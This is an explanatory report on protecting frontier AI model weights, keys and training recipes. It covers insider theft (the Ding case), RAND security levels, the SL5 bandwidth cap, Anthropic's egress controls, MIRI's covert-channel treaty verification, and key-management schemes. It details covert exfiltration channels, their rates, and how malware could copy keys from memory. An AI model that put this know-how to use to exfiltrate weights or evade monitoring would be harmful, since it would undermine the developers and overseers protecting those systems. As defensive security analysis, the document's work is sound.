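Tacit knowledge probably protects a complicated system much better than it protects a compact idea. Google's system for linking thousands of chips depends on Google's own hardware and software, whereas the loss function above needs very little else, and an experienced team could test it on a small model within days. A state that steals a recipe may also employ engineers who have trained similar models and can work out whatever the recipe omits.

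If the most valuable knowledge is in people's heads, a thief's best approach is to recruit those people, which an air gap around the computers would not prevent. When a business partner asked Ding whether Google's internal library was confidential, he replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job.

### People compared with hidden channels

Participants in the RAND workshop similarly and consistently ranked human intelligence first among the threats to insights. Human intelligence means recruiting, pressuring or tricking people into giving up secrets, including through bribery, blackmail, seduction and planting a spy as a job applicant. Participants also worried about employees giving something away by accident, in a conference talk or over dinner.

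Five of the six attacks that RAND added for insights involve what people know, say or leave on view: questioning staff in apparently innocent conversation, learning secrets from former employees, watching or listening from outside a building, hiding a recording device inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The sixth is the poisoned model. In the earlier report on weights, watching a screen was useful mainly as a step towards another attack, such as stealing a password, but it can be enough on its own to steal an insight.

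Some of these methods take little time and no malicious software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 Ponemon Institute study in which testers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking around the offices of 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes. The study covered companies in general, so a guarded AI laboratory should do better, but its researchers also work in airports and at conferences.

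Hidden listening devices can work for years. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and American intelligence didn't find it until 1952. The device had no battery and transmitted only when someone outside aimed a radio signal at it. Isolating computers doesn't protect against a device like this, because it picks up what people say in the room.

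A covert channel still has some advantages over a human source. It copies numbers exactly, while a person may misremember the fourth decimal place of a setting. It can also keep transmitting as the recipe changes, whereas a human source might confess. But somebody has to get malicious software into the cluster and a receiver close to it, which may require a human accomplice if the data centre is guarded. If that accomplice is a researcher who knows the recipe, the attacker doesn't need the channel. The channel is more useful to an attacker who has recruited a technician or tampered with an equipment delivery but has no source in the research team.

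The comparison comes out differently for a data key. No employee knows the key, so an attacker can't get it by questioning staff, and a covert channel may be one of the few ways to get it out of an isolated hall. Similarly, the RAND report considers side channels more practical for stealing insights than weights, and singles out the keys and credentials that protect systems containing insights.

The panel's focus on people could partly reflect who was on it. Three of the 20 experts specialised in human intelligence and only one in radio attacks. However, the experts also judged that even the weakest attackers could exploit several ordinary failures, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. All of the covert channels in the laboratory experiments are harder to exploit than these failures.

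### How Linwei Ding copied Google's documents

Ding's case shows that an insider can remove a very large amount of material slowly, by a method that takes no technical skill. He joined Google in 2019 and worked on systems that connect thousands of AI chips to train one model. In May 2022, while a Chinese start-up was recruiting him, he began uploading documents to a personal Google account.

According to The Wire China's account of the trial, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes application on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google had software to detect employees taking confidential files, but it relied partly on details such as a document's author and original folder, which copying and pasting removed. Google's upload and download monitoring also recorded about six million events a day, so a few hundred files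 did not stand out.

By early December 2023, Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, including 4,374 screenshots. Google had noticed only 66 files, some of which contained information about other employees. An investigator interviewed Ding by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, raising money for his own company, and an intern had been swiping his badge at the office in California.

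Google discovered the rest later that month, when someone outside the company reported that Ding had presented to investors in Beijing. On one slide, he offered to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform for Chinese conditions. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to China.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. In summarizing the ruling, Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized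 and feeble".

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). The US State Department sanctioned his business network in October, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that he was appealing.

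The documents described chips and the software that manages them, so they were not a training recipe in the narrow sense. RAND's definition of an insight excludes hardware but includes methods for spreading training across many machines. At about 3,000 characters per page, the text alone would come to 42 megabytes and take more than ten years to leak at one bit per second. If each screenshot took up half a megabyte, the collection would exceed two gigabytes and take about 40 days to leak at five kilobits per second.

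Ding didn't need a slow channel, because his laptop was connected to the internet, but his average rate was still low. He took 42 megabytes of text over the 19 months from the first upload to the interview, which is about seven bits per second. A company that watches only for transfers large enough to contain model weights would have missed him. An air gap around the training cluster would not have stopped him either, because he took the documents from an internal website that he could open on his laptop.

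### Five security levels for insights

RAND proposes five insight security levels, each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it and assumes the corresponding protection for model weights. Weights reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, so a leaked data key can expose part of a recipe as well as a model.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | How teams share insights | Examples of other measures |
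|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and several days | Any employee can read them | Monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | A professional with up to $10,000 and several weeks | Managers share what a team needs | Encrypted disks, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with logged transfers | No personal devices or removable drives |
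| 4 | 100 specialists with up to $10 million and a year | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Isolated networks, two-person access, travel rules |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with up to $1 billion and several years | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | No remote work, possibly housing on site |

The main idea is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how a secret recipe depends on it. Without precautions, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the team that owns the recipe gives her a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, the company logs the transfer, and an unusual pattern of requests sets off an alert. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the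 recipe, and she receives a written summary on a removable drive that two people handle under supervision.

Even at level 5, Dr Chen learns something. A summary of how the recipe responds to different data may be only a few sentences long and could be valuable by itself. Compartments reduce how much one person can give away, but a research team that shared nothing would struggle to do research. The experts generally accepted that the highest levels would be necessary against the strongest attackers and very costly, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost for a particular company.

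Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice that many companies already follow. Levels 4 and 5 would take years to prepare, because they require special buildings, background checks and possibly government help. Level 3 is meant to stop attackers like Ding. Its ban on removable drives would not have affected him, but document labels that survive copying, controls on the clipboard and screenshots, and closer monitoring of individual behaviour might have.

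### Copies outside the cluster

An air gap around a training cluster protects the copy of the recipe on the cluster. It stops an intruder on the office network from reading the cluster's configuration files, training logs and code, and it leaves malicious software on the cluster with only slow or risky ways to send them out. This protection is most useful for the code and detailed logs, which are too large to leak quickly and too detailed for anyone to memorise.

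Isolating the cluster doesn't protect researchers' planning documents for the run, their chat messages about it or their memories of it. A company can isolate its cluster well and still keep its recipe on a website that every engineer can read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some companies to do roughly this, and give the example of one that protects its weights at level 4 but its insights only at level 2.

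A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the other copies matter. Suppose 50 people know the recipe and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, while the cluster has a 5 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 42.5 per cent. A perfect air gap around the cluster lowers it only to 39.5 per cent. Cutting the number of people who know the recipe to ten, without an air gap, lowers it to about 14 per cent, and doing both lowers it to just under 10 per cent. The air gap removes a larger share of the remaining risk when fewer people know the recipe.

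To get the full benefit of an air gap in protecting a recipe, a company would have to isolate its research as well as its training. Level 5 comes close by keeping the most sensitive insights on isolated networks and restricting all work on them to approved buildings. But unless the researchers live on site, they go home, and one of them can explain a 3,000-word recipe in 20 minutes.

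## Two designs that accept a slow leak: the SL5 standard and a treaty-verification proposal

No working AI facility can keep every byte inside, because researchers go home and results have to leave the machines that produce them. Two proposals from 2026 therefore try to limit how fast data gets out. The draft SL5 standard uses a hardware cap to slow the data leaving the machines that hold a model's weights, so that stealing the weights would take years. MIRI's proposal for verifying AI treaties allows a few kilobits per second of hidden traffic, because a government could do little secret AI work over a connection that slow. Both limits would let an encryption key out in a fraction of a second. This hardly matters to a treaty inspector, but how much it matters to a company guarding its weights depends on where the encrypted copies are.

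### The air-gapped network and the Weight Enclave

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of the five levels in RAND's 2024 report on model weights. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. The group hopes AI companies will be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. This draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips.

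Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 standard mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the company can accept an air gap even though that rules out serving customers over the internet.

The design has an outer zone and an inner one. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network. Researchers work there, and it can include several data centres and city offices. Inside it are the Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights of the most capable models and do all the work that needs direct access to them, such as training and running the models. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only software that the company has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively there. If a model in the enclave designs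 an experiment, the experiment's code runs in the outer zone, in a sandbox with few privileges.

The lines between sites run outside the secured areas, so the company has to encrypt everything on them. The standard requires two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. An eavesdropper can still record the ciphertext, which makes the keys in those devices two more small secrets worth stealing. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether any long-distance line can be secured against a state.

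### The bandwidth cap

Hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave limits how fast data can leave. An intruder who controls the software inside can't raise the limit, and it works even if nobody notices the theft. The draft leaves the number open, because it depends on the size of the model and on how long the company wants a theft to take:

r = S / T

Here r is the cap in bits per second, S is the size of the weights in bits and T is the shortest acceptable time for stealing them. For a one-terabyte model and a T of ten years, the cap is about 25 kilobits per second.

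Thiergart and colleagues say this assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and that the company needs other controls if it isn't. A rough calculation suggests that this assumption may be hard to meet. Language models write in tokens of about four characters, or 32 bits without compression, so a cap of 25 kilobits per second allows about 800 tokens per second. That is enough for 16 copies of a model that each write 50 tokens per second, but a company that had automated its research might run thousands. The raw text from 1,000 copies would need 1.6 megabits per second, and at that rate a terabyte of weights could leave in 58 days.

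The standard suggests several ways to shrink the outputs. The enclave can strip out a model's reasoning and send only its answer, combine many results into one, or send a short experiment plan for less capable models outside to carry out. In the example, the company would have to cut the text to about a sixtieth of its original size. Compression would provide part of that reduction. With a larger model, the company could cut less, since a ten-terabyte model allows ten times the output rate.

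Under a cap of 25 kilobits per second, a 32-byte key can leave in about a hundredth of a second and a 20-kilobyte training recipe in about six seconds. The standard also calls for monitoring how much data leaves and what it looks like, but the key would be hard to notice in the 270 megabytes that the cap allows each day.

A key that gets past the cap only reaches the outer zone, which has its own air gap. A thief then needs a second way out, such as a covert channel or a person with a storage device. This is a real obstacle, but malicious software is probably easier to hide in the outer zone because more people work there and it runs code that humans have not fully reviewed.

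The cap does little to protect a training recipe, because much of the research happens in the outer zone and the recipe may well be there already. Only the outer air gap and the rules for staff protect the recipe.

### A looser cap at Anthropic

The idea of a cap is older than the SL5 draft. RAND's 2024 report recommended physical limits on the bandwidth between networks that hold weights and the outside world. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes most of the company's new security measures as established good practice but calls this one more experimental.

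Anthropic intends the limit to work with detection. Unusually heavy traffic raises an alarm and security systems can then block it, so the limit only has to delay a thief until somebody notices. This allows a much higher rate than SL5 does. A company that expects to notice a theft within a week can let 13 megabits per second out of an enclave with a one-terabyte model, about 500 times the rate at which stealing the weights would take ten years. Anthropic didn't give its own figure in the announcement, but said it expected to lower its limits over time. It also found that introducing the controls forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

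Stealing only a key would not set off an alarm designed to detect the theft of terabytes. Anthropic also designed the controls to resist criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not the attackers most likely to use a covert channel, who are sophisticated insiders and state attackers who target the company specifically.

The controls were still in place in April 2026, when Anthropic listed them first among its ten most notable protections for weights, with the same attackers out of scope. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company again listed ten controls in August, including the bandwidth limits. It redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so an outsider can't tell how well the limits work.

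At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the company had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This reduces the number of routes out, but a key can still leave by any route the company has approved. In 2025 Anthropic described its bandwidth controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary to protect model weights.

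### Encrypted drives and the cap

A company with two Weight Enclaves will sometimes need to copy a model from one to the other. The standard forbids a direct network connection between enclaves, and copying the model under the cap in the example would take ten years, so the company has to move it on an encrypted drive.

This puts a complete encrypted copy of the weights outside the enclave. A thief who copied the drive in transit would then need only the data key, which could get out under the cap in a hundredth of a second. Without a copy of the drive, the thief would have to wait ten years for the weights to get out.

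The number of drives could be large. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative example, two sites that train one model together and exchange their updates by drive every day. With one drive going each way, that is 730 trips a year. An update can be about as large as a working model, though it isn't one itself. A thief who had the starting weights and every later update could in principle work out the finished model. The draft calls for physical safeguards in transit, which would have to work on nearly every trip.

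Using a separate key for each drive, and destroying both the key and the drive's contents after delivery, would limit the damage from a leaked key to one shipment. But the receiving site needs the key too, and the obvious way to send something so small is over the network. If legitimate encrypted keys regularly cross the boundary, a stolen key will be harder to detect through monitoring, because both look like short random strings.

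### Shielding against radio, sound and power signals

The cap applies only to the network connection, so the standard relies on the building to block leaks by radio waves or sound. Rooms that handle protected information must have radio shielding, soundproof walls and dedicated equipment to smooth the power supply. The standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from these rooms, which would rule out the smartwatch in Guri's ultrasound experiment. Network cables from a Weight Enclave must run through hardened or alarmed conduits once they leave the secure area, even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary rules for secret government facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic.

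Racks that process the most capable models also need enclosures shielded to NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification, though Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the enclosures must meet it in full or weaker shielding would be enough. MIRI reports that some enclosures built to this specification weaken radio signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

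The choice hardly matters for weights, but it could determine whether a key is safe. The next table shows the effect of two levels of shielding on Guri's memory radio at three metres, again assuming the bit rate falls in proportion to the channel's capacity.

| Shielding | Bits per second | 256-bit key | 70 gigabytes of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | about 18 years |
| 60 decibels | 0.03 | 2.3 hours | about 560,000 years |
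| 100 decibels | 0.000003 | 2.6 years | billions of years |

With 60 decibels of shielding, malicious software could still leak a key overnight. With 100 decibels, a company that changes its keys every year would replace each key before this channel could leak it. The margin would be smaller if the attacker had a better or closer antenna, or if openings for air and cables weakened the shielding.

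The SL5 standard adopts part of a US government directive on building rooms that hold secret intelligence. A company concerned only with the theft of weights and cryptographic keys can follow less of the directive than one that also fears sabotage, uncontrolled AI systems or the theft of algorithms. Keys therefore count as a main target even in the narrowest version, but training recipes don't. This division makes sense for some measures, such as soundproofing, which does little for weights on a disk but protects a recipe that researchers discuss aloud.

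### Checking a treaty when the owner is the suspect

MIRI's technical governance team addresses a different problem, which is how several countries could verify an agreement that forbids certain kinds of AI training. Each country owns its data centres, and the others want proof that it isn't cheating. They could tap the network cables and automatically check that the traffic matches what the owner has declared. This fails if the owner can move data around the taps by a hidden route.

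The inspectors face an opponent with far more freedom than a thief, because the owner controls the building and can hide special transmitters inside the servers. The malicious software in Guri's experiments could use only ordinary parts. The table lists some of the fastest rates MIRI collected for such channels, with its main defence against each.

| Path | Rate | Time for 70 gigabytes | Main defence |
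|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from ordinary memory chips | 300 kilobits per second, very close | 22 days | Metal enclosure and jamming |
| Ultrasound through air | 800 kilobits per second at 70 cm | 8 days | Metal sheets between racks, listening sensors |
| Vibration through 6 cm of steel | 17 megabits per second | 9 hours | Gaps between racks, vibration-damping mounts |
| Sound through steel and water | 4 megabits per second | 39 hours | Coolant that falls through open air in a tank |
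| Signals on power cables | a few megabits per second | 1–3 days | Filters and added noise |

But the inspectors can deter cheating without closing every gap, because a country that has signed a treaty has a lot to lose if they catch it even once, whereas a thief can fail many times and keep trying. MIRI suggests that the inspectors keep the sensitivity of their sensors secret, so that the owner can't know which signals are faint enough to go undetected.

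The treaty-verification proposal can also tolerate a small leak. When a training run is split across machines in the most common way, they exchange updates about as large as the model after every step. For a 70-billion-parameter model at five kilobits per second, one exchange would take three and a half years. Even if a cheater compressed each update a thousandfold, each exchange would take 31 hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

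### How the layers reduce the rate

MIRI uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem to combine the defences into one limit:

C ≤ B × log₂(1 + P × a / J)

C and B are again the channel's capacity and the width of its frequency band. P is the strongest signal the owner can send without being caught, a is the fraction of it that gets through the shielding, and J is the power of the jamming noise. Inspections and sensors lower P, metal enclosures lower a, and jammers raise J. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, the formula is close to

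C ≈ 1.44 × B × P × a / J

A tenfold improvement in any layer then cuts the rate tenfold, and the improvements multiply.

Jamming would seem to blind the inspectors' sensors as well as the cheat's receiver. MIRI proposes two ways around this, both borrowed from radio warfare. The inspectors can briefly switch the jammer off at times the owner can't predict, and listen then. Or they can leave it on and give their sensor a copy of the noise pattern to subtract. Ordinary radio equipment has already used this method to remove all but about an eight-thousandth of its own noise.

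Power cables are one source of the tolerated kilobits per second. A filter has to let through the mains current, and commercial filters also pass other signals up to roughly 10 kilohertz. A signal as strong as the noise could then carry 10 kilobits per second on each cable, or 640 kilobits per second across the 64 cables in eight racks. MIRI estimates that jamming with a known noise pattern would reduce each cable to tens of bits per second. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would still carry a total of 3.2 kilobits per second, and a single cable could carry a key in five seconds.

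Tightening that limit enough to protect keys would be very hard. If the inspectors had already held a one-gigahertz radio band to one kilobit per second, the combined layers would have to cut the leak rate by another factor of 120 million to make a 256-bit key take a year to leak.

The theorem also gives a long-run limit, so Moskowitz and Kang's objection about short messages applies to it. If a jammer failed for a few seconds, a key could leak, but almost none of a model's weights could.

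### Inspections and cost

The last layer is to open some of the hardware and look for anything hidden. If a fraction p of the racks contain hidden equipment and inspectors examine n racks at random, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors never miss anything in a rack they examine, taking ten racks apart gives them a 65 per cent chance of catching the owner when one rack in ten is rigged, but only a 1 per cent chance when one in a thousand is. Random inspections are therefore better at finding a large secret training run, which needs many machines, than a single implant that sends out a key. They are also expensive, since destroying ten racks at MIRI's price of $4 million per rack costs $40 million each time.

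MIRI estimates that parts for the other defences would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. The estimate assumes mass production, leaves out guards and inspections, and is based on three weeks of research. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers now build suitable power filters to order, so nobody knows what they would cost if mass-produced. Nobody has built the whole system, and MIRI recommends building a prototype and having people try to defeat it before any government relies on the design.

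### Small messages under a treaty

The owner of a data centre already has its encryption keys and training recipes, and can send them to anyone from an ordinary telephone. Inspectors therefore gain nothing by trying to keep these from leaving the facility. Inspectors want to detect hidden computing, which usually requires moving a lot of data.

One important exception is a secret model that fits inside a single monitored unit, because text is small and the model needs only a slow channel to receive questions and send answers. Five kilobits per second is enough for about 13 million tokens a day, or roughly ten million words. MIRI notes that a modern rack-scale server has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest models, so the model would fit.

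This is probably why MIRI calls such a channel only "borderline useless" for running a model secretly, and suggests wiping the machines' memory from time to time. After each wipe, the owner would have to bring the secret weights back in, which would take years over such a slow channel. The owner's best way around this would be to hide a drive with the weights inside a server, but inspectors would open servers to look for undeclared drives, among other things.

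A treaty could also put the owner's secrets at risk. The inspectors' antennas would sit inside the metal enclosure, close to the racks, and subtracting the jamming noise would let them pick up signals that nobody outside could. Xiao and colleagues read the designs of AI models from radio noise up to about six metres away. Nobody has tested whether a treaty sensor could do the same, but a foreign intelligence service would have an obvious reason to try. Inspectors who take a server away for study might also extract the attestation keys from its processors, since they would have as much time as they needed.

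### What 5 kilobits per second allows

The next table compares the three designs.

| | SL5 standard | Anthropic's controls | Treaty proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Weights, keys and research | Weights | Limits on how a country uses its AI chips |
| Main opponent | The most capable states | Criminals, activists and corporate spies | The owner of the data centre |
| Limit | Hardware cap, number still open | Network limit, figure not announced | A few kilobits per second of hidden traffic |
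| Needs to detect the leak | No | Yes | Yes, often enough to deter |
| Effect of a leaked key | Opens any encrypted copy outside | Opens any encrypted copy outside | None on the treaty |

A channel of five kilobits per second can carry 54 megabytes a day, which is enough for 1.7 million 256-bit keys or many small models. A company that used this figure from the treaty proposal to protect its own secrets would be fairly safe against the theft of a large unencrypted model but would have no protection for anything else. MIRI doesn't suggest this use, and contrasts its own problem with guarding a secret, where one mistake can be enough to lose it.

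Some data centres might need to meet both designs' requirements, because a country under a treaty would still want to protect its model weights from theft. The requirements conflict in places. The SL5 standard bans cameras and microphones from secure rooms and allows outsiders in only with an escort, while treaty inspectors would need to install their own cameras and sensors and arrive unannounced. The owner could escort the inspectors, and both sides could agree that sensor recordings stay in the building and only alarms leave it. Before a server left the building for study, the owner would have to erase its keys and remove its processors from the key service's list of accepted processors.

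## Key management: hardware modules, split control and rotation

A bandwidth cap can keep a model's weights from leaking but not the 32-byte key that decrypts them, so an operator has to protect the key wherever it exists in readable form. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) contains the US government's general advice on protecting keys. It is a draft, and NIST's previous revision applies until the agency finishes it. This section's example is the data key for one encrypted copy of the 70-gigabyte model and the wrapping key that encrypts that data key.

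### Generating the key

The data key starts as 256 random bits. Barker and Barker say keys should come from a module that has passed testing under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices and programs that handle keys. But such a module can be ordinary software running on a server, in which case the key is readable in the server's memory from the start. Malicious software with enough privileges could copy the key from memory and leak it through a slow channel.

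The random number generator starts from a small secret called a seed, a short string of truly random bits from which it calculates further bits. Anyone who learns the seed may be able to recalculate the keys that the generator produces before it takes in fresh randomness. A leaked seed could be worse than a leaked key because it could expose the keys to several models.

### Storing the wrapping key in hardware

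A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. A server sends the HSM a wrapped data key, which the HSM unwraps internally with the wrapping key. FIPS 140-3 defines four security levels for both hardware and software.

| Level | Physical protection | How operators identify themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | No requirement |
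| 2 | Seals or locks that show tampering | By role, such as administrator |
| 3 | A high chance of detecting tampering and responding to it | As individuals |
| 4 | A very high chance of detecting entry from any direction, followed by immediate erasure of readable keys | With two of a password, a physical token and a biometric |

At Level 3 and above, a secret key may enter or leave the module only in encrypted form, over a trusted channel, or in separate parts. At Level 1, the module often depends on the host computer and the building for its security. A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's claim that a product is "FIPS validated" unless the claim includes the level.

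Thiergart and colleagues require at least Level 3 for the encryption devices on lines between sites. They set no minimum level for the module that holds the wrapping key, and leave other uses of cryptography to existing government frameworks and company policy. This is a notable gap in a standard meant to defend against the most capable states, although version 0.1 covers only part of what SL5 will need.

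A good HSM keeps the wrapping key out of the server's memory, so malicious software on the server cannot send the key anywhere. But the software may be able to use the server's login to have the HSM unwrap data keys. If the server normally has permission to do this, the HSM cannot distinguish these requests from legitimate ones.

### The data key in memory

Manufacturers design HSMs for short operations such as signing and unwrapping keys, not for decrypting terabytes of weights. The HSM therefore sends the data key to the machine that loads the model. Barker and Barker require encryption for any key that leaves an HSM, but the receiving machine must decrypt the key to use it. An operator can therefore keep the wrapping key in a Level 4 module and still have the data key exposed in an ordinary server's memory.

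A server that decrypts the model at one gigabyte per second needs the key for 70 seconds. A careful program then erases it, but malicious software can copy the key in a moment during those 70 seconds and send the copy out later, whether that takes four minutes or four months. If 1,000 servers each load the model once a week, the key appears in memory 52,000 times a year, and a thief needs only one infected server.

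Ordinary operating system features can also leave a copy of the key on disk. A computer may write part of its memory to disk when memory runs short, or all of it when the computer hibernates. A crash dump can also preserve a key, and Microsoft once thought it had lost its signing key this way. At their third level for protecting insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend turning off hibernation, encrypting whatever the system moves from memory to disk, and clearing sensitive data from memory after use where possible. At the fourth level, they recommend preventing the system from moving memory to disk at all and encrypting the memory itself if the hardware allows it.

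Thiergart and colleagues try to keep the key out of the server. Control SC-28(3) of the SL5 standard requires each AI accelerator in a Weight Enclave to have a secure element, a separate, protected part of the chip that stores keys where the host server cannot read them. The data key can then travel to the accelerator in encrypted form, and the accelerator decrypts the weights itself, so malicious software on the server would have access only to ciphertext.

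The accelerator still holds the weights in readable form, but they are too large to send out through a slow channel. An attacker who wants the key has to break the secure element, get malicious code approved for the accelerator, or attack the chip physically. The standard includes measures against each of these attacks, such as erasing sensitive data when the chip detects tampering. But today's commercial accelerators do not meet all of its requirements, and chipmakers need years to add new security features.

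The secure element also holds an identity key, which the manufacturer may embed permanently in the chip. A company cannot replace an embedded key, so if it leaks, the company has to stop accepting that chip as genuine.

### Three shares out of five

A hardware security module (HSM) protects the wrapping key well, but an attacker still has only one device to compromise. For the most sensitive keys, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add threshold cryptography at their third level. Threshold cryptography divides a key into shares, so that a minimum number of shareholders must cooperate to use it.

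Adi Shamir, one of the researchers who later recovered an RSA key from the sound of a laptop, published the best-known way to make the shares in 1979. For a small example, suppose the key is 19 and all calculations are modulo 31, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 31. The key's owner picks two random numbers, 5 and 4, and uses them in a formula:

f(x) = 19 + 5x + 4x² (mod 31)

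The owner gives f(1) to the first holder, f(2) to the second, and so on:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 28 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 20 |

Any three points determine the curve, and the key is its value at x = 0. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can calculate it like this:

3 × 28 − 3 × 14 + 8 = 50, which is 19 (mod 31)

Other groups of three use different multipliers. Holders 2, 3 and 4 calculate 6 × 14 − 8 × 8 + 3 × 10, which is also 50 and gives 19 again.

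Two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about the key. Holders 1 and 2 know only that the key is 42 plus the third share (mod 31). The third share could be any number from 0 to 30, so the key could be too.

Barker and Barker require this property and forbid simply cutting a key into pieces. A thief with half of a 128-bit key has to guess only the other 64 bits. Ten thousand machines, each testing a billion keys a second, could try every possibility in about three weeks.

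Splitting a key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, means an attacker has to get into three places. It doesn't make the key much slower to leak, because each share of a 256-bit key is about as long as the key itself. Three shares take about 13 minutes to send at one bit per second. If all five holders are servers running the same software under the same administrator, one flaw or stolen login may expose them all.

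The holders can also refresh their shares without changing the key by adding the values of a second random formula that is zero at x = 0, such as 2x + 3x². The first three shares change from 28, 14 and 8 to 2, 30 and 10, which still give 19. A thief who combines the old share from holder 1 with the new ones from holders 2 and 3 gets 4 instead, so a thief has to copy three shares between one refresh and the next.

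### When the whole key comes back together

With simple secret sharing, someone has to combine the shares to use the key. The whole key is then in one machine's memory, and malicious software on that machine can copy it.

Threshold cryptography can avoid this for some public-key methods. In these, unwrapping a data key involves raising a number c to the power of the secret key. In the small example, the exponents are also modulo 31. Each holder raises c to the power of their own share and sends only the result. A combining machine then calculates:

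c¹⁹ = (c²⁸)³ × c⁸ ÷ (c¹⁴)³

The combining machine gets c¹⁹ without receiving the key or a share. With numbers of realistic size, it also cannot work out the key from the result.

Threshold cryptography protects the wrapping key even while it is in use. But the operation recovers the data key, which then exists whole on the machine that loads the weights. Researchers have also found ways to split AES decryption between several machines, but this is much slower than ordinary decryption and still produces readable weights. Threshold cryptography therefore does little to protect against malicious software on the loading machine.

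### Two people for one operation

Dual authorization means that two people must approve an operation. Control AC-3(2) of the SL5 standard requires it for sensitive operations that each company chooses, with emphasis on those involving the most capable models or their keys. For operations on weights, one of the two approvers must be a custodian with the highest of the standard's five clearance levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce a similar rule at their fourth level.

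Thiergart and colleagues allow companies to enforce the two-person rule either by splitting knowledge of a key between people or by using software that collects two approvals. The software is more convenient, but an administrator who can edit its settings may be able to remove the second approval. If two people hold separate shares of the key, editing the settings doesn't give the administrator the missing share.

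People cannot realistically approve 52,000 loads a year, so a company would probably reserve dual authorization for rarer operations, such as exporting a key, restoring one from backup or changing the key service's rules. This would stop the intruder described earlier, who takes over one administrator's account and grants themselves access to the weights. It wouldn't stop malicious software from copying the data key during a load that two people had approved.

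### Backing up the key

A developer that loses a data key can no longer decrypt the copy of the weights encrypted under it. Barker and Barker allow backups of both data keys and wrapping keys, but suggest that an operator may be better off without a backup if it can continue by creating a new key. For example, a developer with two encrypted copies of a model, each under its own data key, could lose one key and still make a replacement copy by decrypting the other copy and encrypting the weights under a new key.

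To see how shares can help with backup, suppose each storage place has an independent 5 per cent chance of having its contents stolen and a 5 per cent chance of having them destroyed.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the owner loses it |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 5% |
| Three full copies | 14% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Five shares, any three of which restore the key | 1 in 860 | 1 in 860 |

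Keeping full copies of a key makes loss less likely but theft more likely. Splitting the key into shares reduces both risks, as long as the shares are kept in places that are unlikely to fail together.

Malicious software cannot reach a backup in an offline safe, at least until someone restores it. A person can still steal it, because a 256-bit key is only 64 hexadecimal characters and fits on a slip of paper. Barker and Barker advise against printing keys in readable form.

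One recommendation for operators that use cloud storage is to choose hardware security modules (HSMs) that support several ways of keeping control of the key. In one, the customer stores encrypted data in the cloud but never sends the key. In another, called double key encryption, the cloud company adds a second layer of encryption to a key the customer has already encrypted, so nobody can recover that key without both parties' keys. Either method would help protect the weights if a contractor copied a backup from cloud storage.

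### Separate keys for copies, sites and compartments

Barker and Barker recommend using each data key to encrypt only a small amount of stored information, such as a single file or disk sector. A developer could divide the 70-gigabyte model into 1,000 files, each with its own key. The keys would total 32 kilobytes, and leaking them all at one bit per second would take about three days, instead of about four minutes for a single key. Some designs go further and make the key itself very large.

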